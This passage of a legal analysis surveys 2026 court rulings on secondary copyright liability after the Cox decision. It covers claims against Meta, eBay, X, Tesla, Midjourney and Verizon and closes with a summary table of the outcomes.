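Six weeks after Tigar's decision, Judge Brandy McMillion in Detroit also considered particular features of a larger product, but she ruled for the defendant on contributory infringement. Eight Mile Style had sued Meta over 243 compositions. Its direct infringement claim over Meta's music libraries survived. Eight Mile also claimed contributory infringement, saying that people used Meta's tools to steal its music. "Original Audio" lets a user take the sound from one post and use it in another, and "Reels Remix" lets a user build a new video around someone else's audio.

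In *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge McMillion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected the claim under both steps of the Cox test. She accepted that Meta encouraged people to use the tools, but refused to treat that as encouragement to infringe because people could also use them lawfully, for example by borrowing a friend's joke with Original Audio. For the same reason, she found that the tools were not tailored to infringement. A separate problem under the first step was that the complaint did not describe any particular user's infringement of the songs.

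McMillion's reasoning supports X's position against the music publishers, who had tried to infer bad intent from the way X promoted music. She refused to draw a similar inference about Meta, which offered its users far more help with music than X did. She ruled on June 16, five days after X filed its final motion in Nashville. Appeals from her court and Trauger's go to the same appeals court.

The decision also suggests that a court could examine a single feature instead of a whole platform without hurting Google's case, because Google's software for building Shopping ads is much more like Meta's tools than like NVIDIA's scripts.

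McMillion dismissed the vicarious claim too. She found that Meta's power to stop or limit the infringement met the control requirement, but that Eight Mile had not connected its songs to Meta's advertising and subscription revenue. The ruling goes against Ochoa's expectation about services funded by advertising, though a complaint with better evidence that the songs attracted users might have survived.

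### eBay's easier win

In *Lee v. SBS*, a federal court in Los Angeles dismissed a contributory claim against eBay on July 9. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and eBay had honored the takedown notices. Cox let eBay win on a motion to dismiss. According to *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (2026), from Eric Goldman's blog, the claim would probably have failed before Cox too, but eBay might have had to pay for a long case first.

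Google won dismissal from the same suit on August 5. The complaint connected Google to direct infringement only by alleging that it operated YouTube, so the decision is weak evidence of how much Cox helps a company that ignores notices.

The law firm White & Case's *The Cox effect* warns shopping sites against complacency, because copyright owners may ask courts to infer bad intent from routine services. They may try, but McMillion refused to infer it from Meta's tools, which shows that a plaintiff will need something more specific.

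### X and the ignored photo notices

X did worse in a suit by Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company that had sent it more than 100 takedown notices. On March 31, six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a federal judge in California let claims of direct, contributory and vicarious infringement proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the judge distinguished the case from Cox v. Sony in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while X had allegedly ignored notices about specific works.

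The distinction is factually fair but legally weak. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it had not encouraged infringement, but a company without such measures has not necessarily encouraged it either. Doing nothing is also the clearest example of the "insufficient action" that Thomas found was not enough for liability. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that the Cox ruling does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement, but a footnote from the first week after the decision is weak support for that conclusion.

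Still, the photographer's case shows that X could not count on Cox to end every claim over ignored notices. The music publishers might have cited that case in Nashville, although they had accused X mainly of responding to notices slowly, not of ignoring them all.

About a week after Cox, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco likewise let the publisher Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim against Meta go ahead. Meta had sent him a letter about the ruling. His opinion did not cite Cox and mostly analyzed what Meta knew, not what it intended, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026). The opinion is therefore poor evidence of how he would apply the new test.

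Meta also asked to raise Cox in a suit by the film company Strike 3 Holdings, and lost its motion to dismiss on June 11. The suit accuses Meta of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download films for AI training (*Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Cox is no defense to the downloading claim if Meta made the copies itself.

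### Musk's repost of a drone video

A ruling against Tesla in September 2026 is harder to explain by timing, because judges had had more than five months to consider the Cox decision. James Quilici, who is representing himself, published a drone video on July 14, 2025. The next day, Sawyer Merritt posted it on X without permission in a message about Tesla's new diner, crediting "WC Drone Productions." On July 21, Elon Musk reposted it and added that Tesla would open more diners if this one did well. Quilici complained to Tesla that day and sent a formal notice in November.

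On September 2, 2026, Judge Josephine Staton in Los Angeles refused to dismiss Quilici's contributory infringement claim against Tesla. Quilici had first sued for direct infringement and switched claims in May, two months after Cox made contributory infringement harder to prove. Rijo (2026), in *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X*, reports that Staton accepted a repost as a possible material contribution to infringement and relied on the credit in the caption as evidence of Tesla's knowledge.

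That reasoning follows the old *Gershwin* test. One way to reconcile it with Cox is to limit Cox to companies that provide services, since Tesla had not provided one to Merritt. On this theory, Musk was another user of X who had helped spread the video. But Thomas's argument that the Copyright Act doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement applies to a carmaker as much as to an internet provider.

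Quilici could instead argue that the repost was inducement. It was a specific act, unlike Cox's failure to disconnect subscribers, and it brought the video to a much larger audience. But inducement means encouraging someone to infringe, and Merritt had posted the video six days before the repost. Quilici could reply that each new viewing caused another unauthorized performance. He would still need to show that Musk intended to cause infringement, not just to publicize a diner.

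The evidence of Tesla's knowledge is also thin. A credit shows that someone else made a video, but not that the maker refused permission. Tesla had reason to know of the problem once Quilici complained, but he mainly accuses it of leaving the post up after that, and Cox rejected liability for that kind of inaction.

The claim most plausibly survived because judges still use parts of the old test, as Heymann had feared. Even McMillion quoted the *Gershwin* formula, including material contribution, before applying the Cox test to Meta. The Tesla order supports allowing one unusual claim to proceed, but it does not explain how knowledge alone could satisfy a test that requires intent.

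Staton's ruling on Musk's account may matter more in other cases. Tesla suggested that the account was personal, but Staton held that Musk had plausibly acted for the company. She reasoned that he allegedly used the account for Tesla's official messages, tagged Tesla in the repost and described its plans, and that Tesla did not distance itself from him. Her approach would have helped the music publishers attribute Musk's posts to X, but it would not have helped them prove that the posts encouraged infringement.

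### The film studios and Midjourney

Midjourney, whose software generates pictures from written descriptions, asked a federal court in California to narrow a copyright suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The motion was still undecided on August 12, 2026, when the studios argued that Midjourney was misreading Cox and that they could still sue it for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

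The studios are right that Cox allows such a claim, because intentionally promoting infringement is inducement. It is harder to say whether Midjourney did that. If the company advertised its software with pictures of Darth Vader and invited customers to make their own, the studios would have a strong case. If it only let customers type in his name, Midjourney could rely on McMillion's distinction between encouraging people to use a tool and encouraging them to infringe.

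Tigar's decision helps the studios somewhat, because they could point to a specific act other than an advertisement, such as a built-in feature for making pictures of a studio's characters. Their argument that the whole image generator is tailored to infringement is weaker, since people can also use it to make original pictures. Cox gives Midjourney no defense to a claim that it infringes directly when its own computers produce the copies.

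### The end of the Verizon suit

The clearest sign of the ruling's effect on internet access providers is that music companies dropped their lawsuit against Verizon. Universal, Sony and Warner music companies had sued in 2024 over subscribers who shared pirated songs, and the court had paused the case to wait for Cox. They dropped it with prejudice on April 22, 2026, four weeks after the decision, according to Media Confidential's *Music Publishers Drop Verizon Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Each side agreed to pay its own costs.

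The companies gave up a claim for more than $2.6 billion, which would cover more than 17,000 works at the statutory maximum. They evidently thought they could not rewrite the claim to satisfy the new test. But no judge decided whether they could, so the dismissal is not a precedent.

Music publishers owned by the same three groups filed their rewritten inducement claim against X less than three weeks after the Verizon suit ended. Their choices suggest that the music industry thought Cox left little chance of winning claims against ordinary access providers, but that a social network might still be liable if publishers could find evidence that it encouraged infringement.

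### The pattern in the rulings

The table leaves out the suits by Entrepreneur Media and Strike 3, which offer little guidance on how to apply the two halves of the test.

| Defendant and service | Claim | Stage | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Shopping ads for T-shirts | Copyright infringement | Dismissal | Role of Cox unclear | Google won |
| Amazon, printing shirts on demand | Direct and vicarious | Summary judgment | Neither half of Cox applies | Going to trial |
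| NVIDIA, scripts for downloading The Pile | Contributory | Motion to dismiss | Both halves | Claim survived |
| Meta, tools for reusing audio | Contributory | Motion to dismiss | Both halves | Meta won |
| eBay, online marketplace | Contributory | Motion to dismiss | Cox, with no sign of intent | eBay won |
| X, hosting photographs | Contributory | Motion to dismiss | Ignored notices; Cox distinguished | Claim survived |
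| Tesla, repost on X | Contributory | Motion to dismiss | Knowledge and material contribution | Claim survived |
| Midjourney, image generator | Secondary infringement | Motion pending on August 12 | Dispute over inducement | Undecided then |
| Verizon, internet access | Contributory | Paused, then dropped | No ruling | Owners gave up |

Judges Tigar and McMillion, who applied the two halves of the Cox test most closely, both examined the feature the plaintiffs complained about. They reached opposite results because NVIDIA's scripts allegedly served only to fetch infringing material, while Meta's tools had ordinary lawful uses. Under that approach, Google has the better argument on tailoring. Inducement is a closer question because Tigar did not require advertising or an explicit invitation to infringe.

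The rulings against X and Tesla do not fit this pattern. They came from the same federal district in California that dismissed the claim against eBay, so trial judges there do not yet agree on how much a company's knowledge of infringement still matters. A copyright owner with a long record of notices that the company ignored therefore has some chance of getting past a motion to dismiss, but is unlikely to win in the end under Thomas's opinion.
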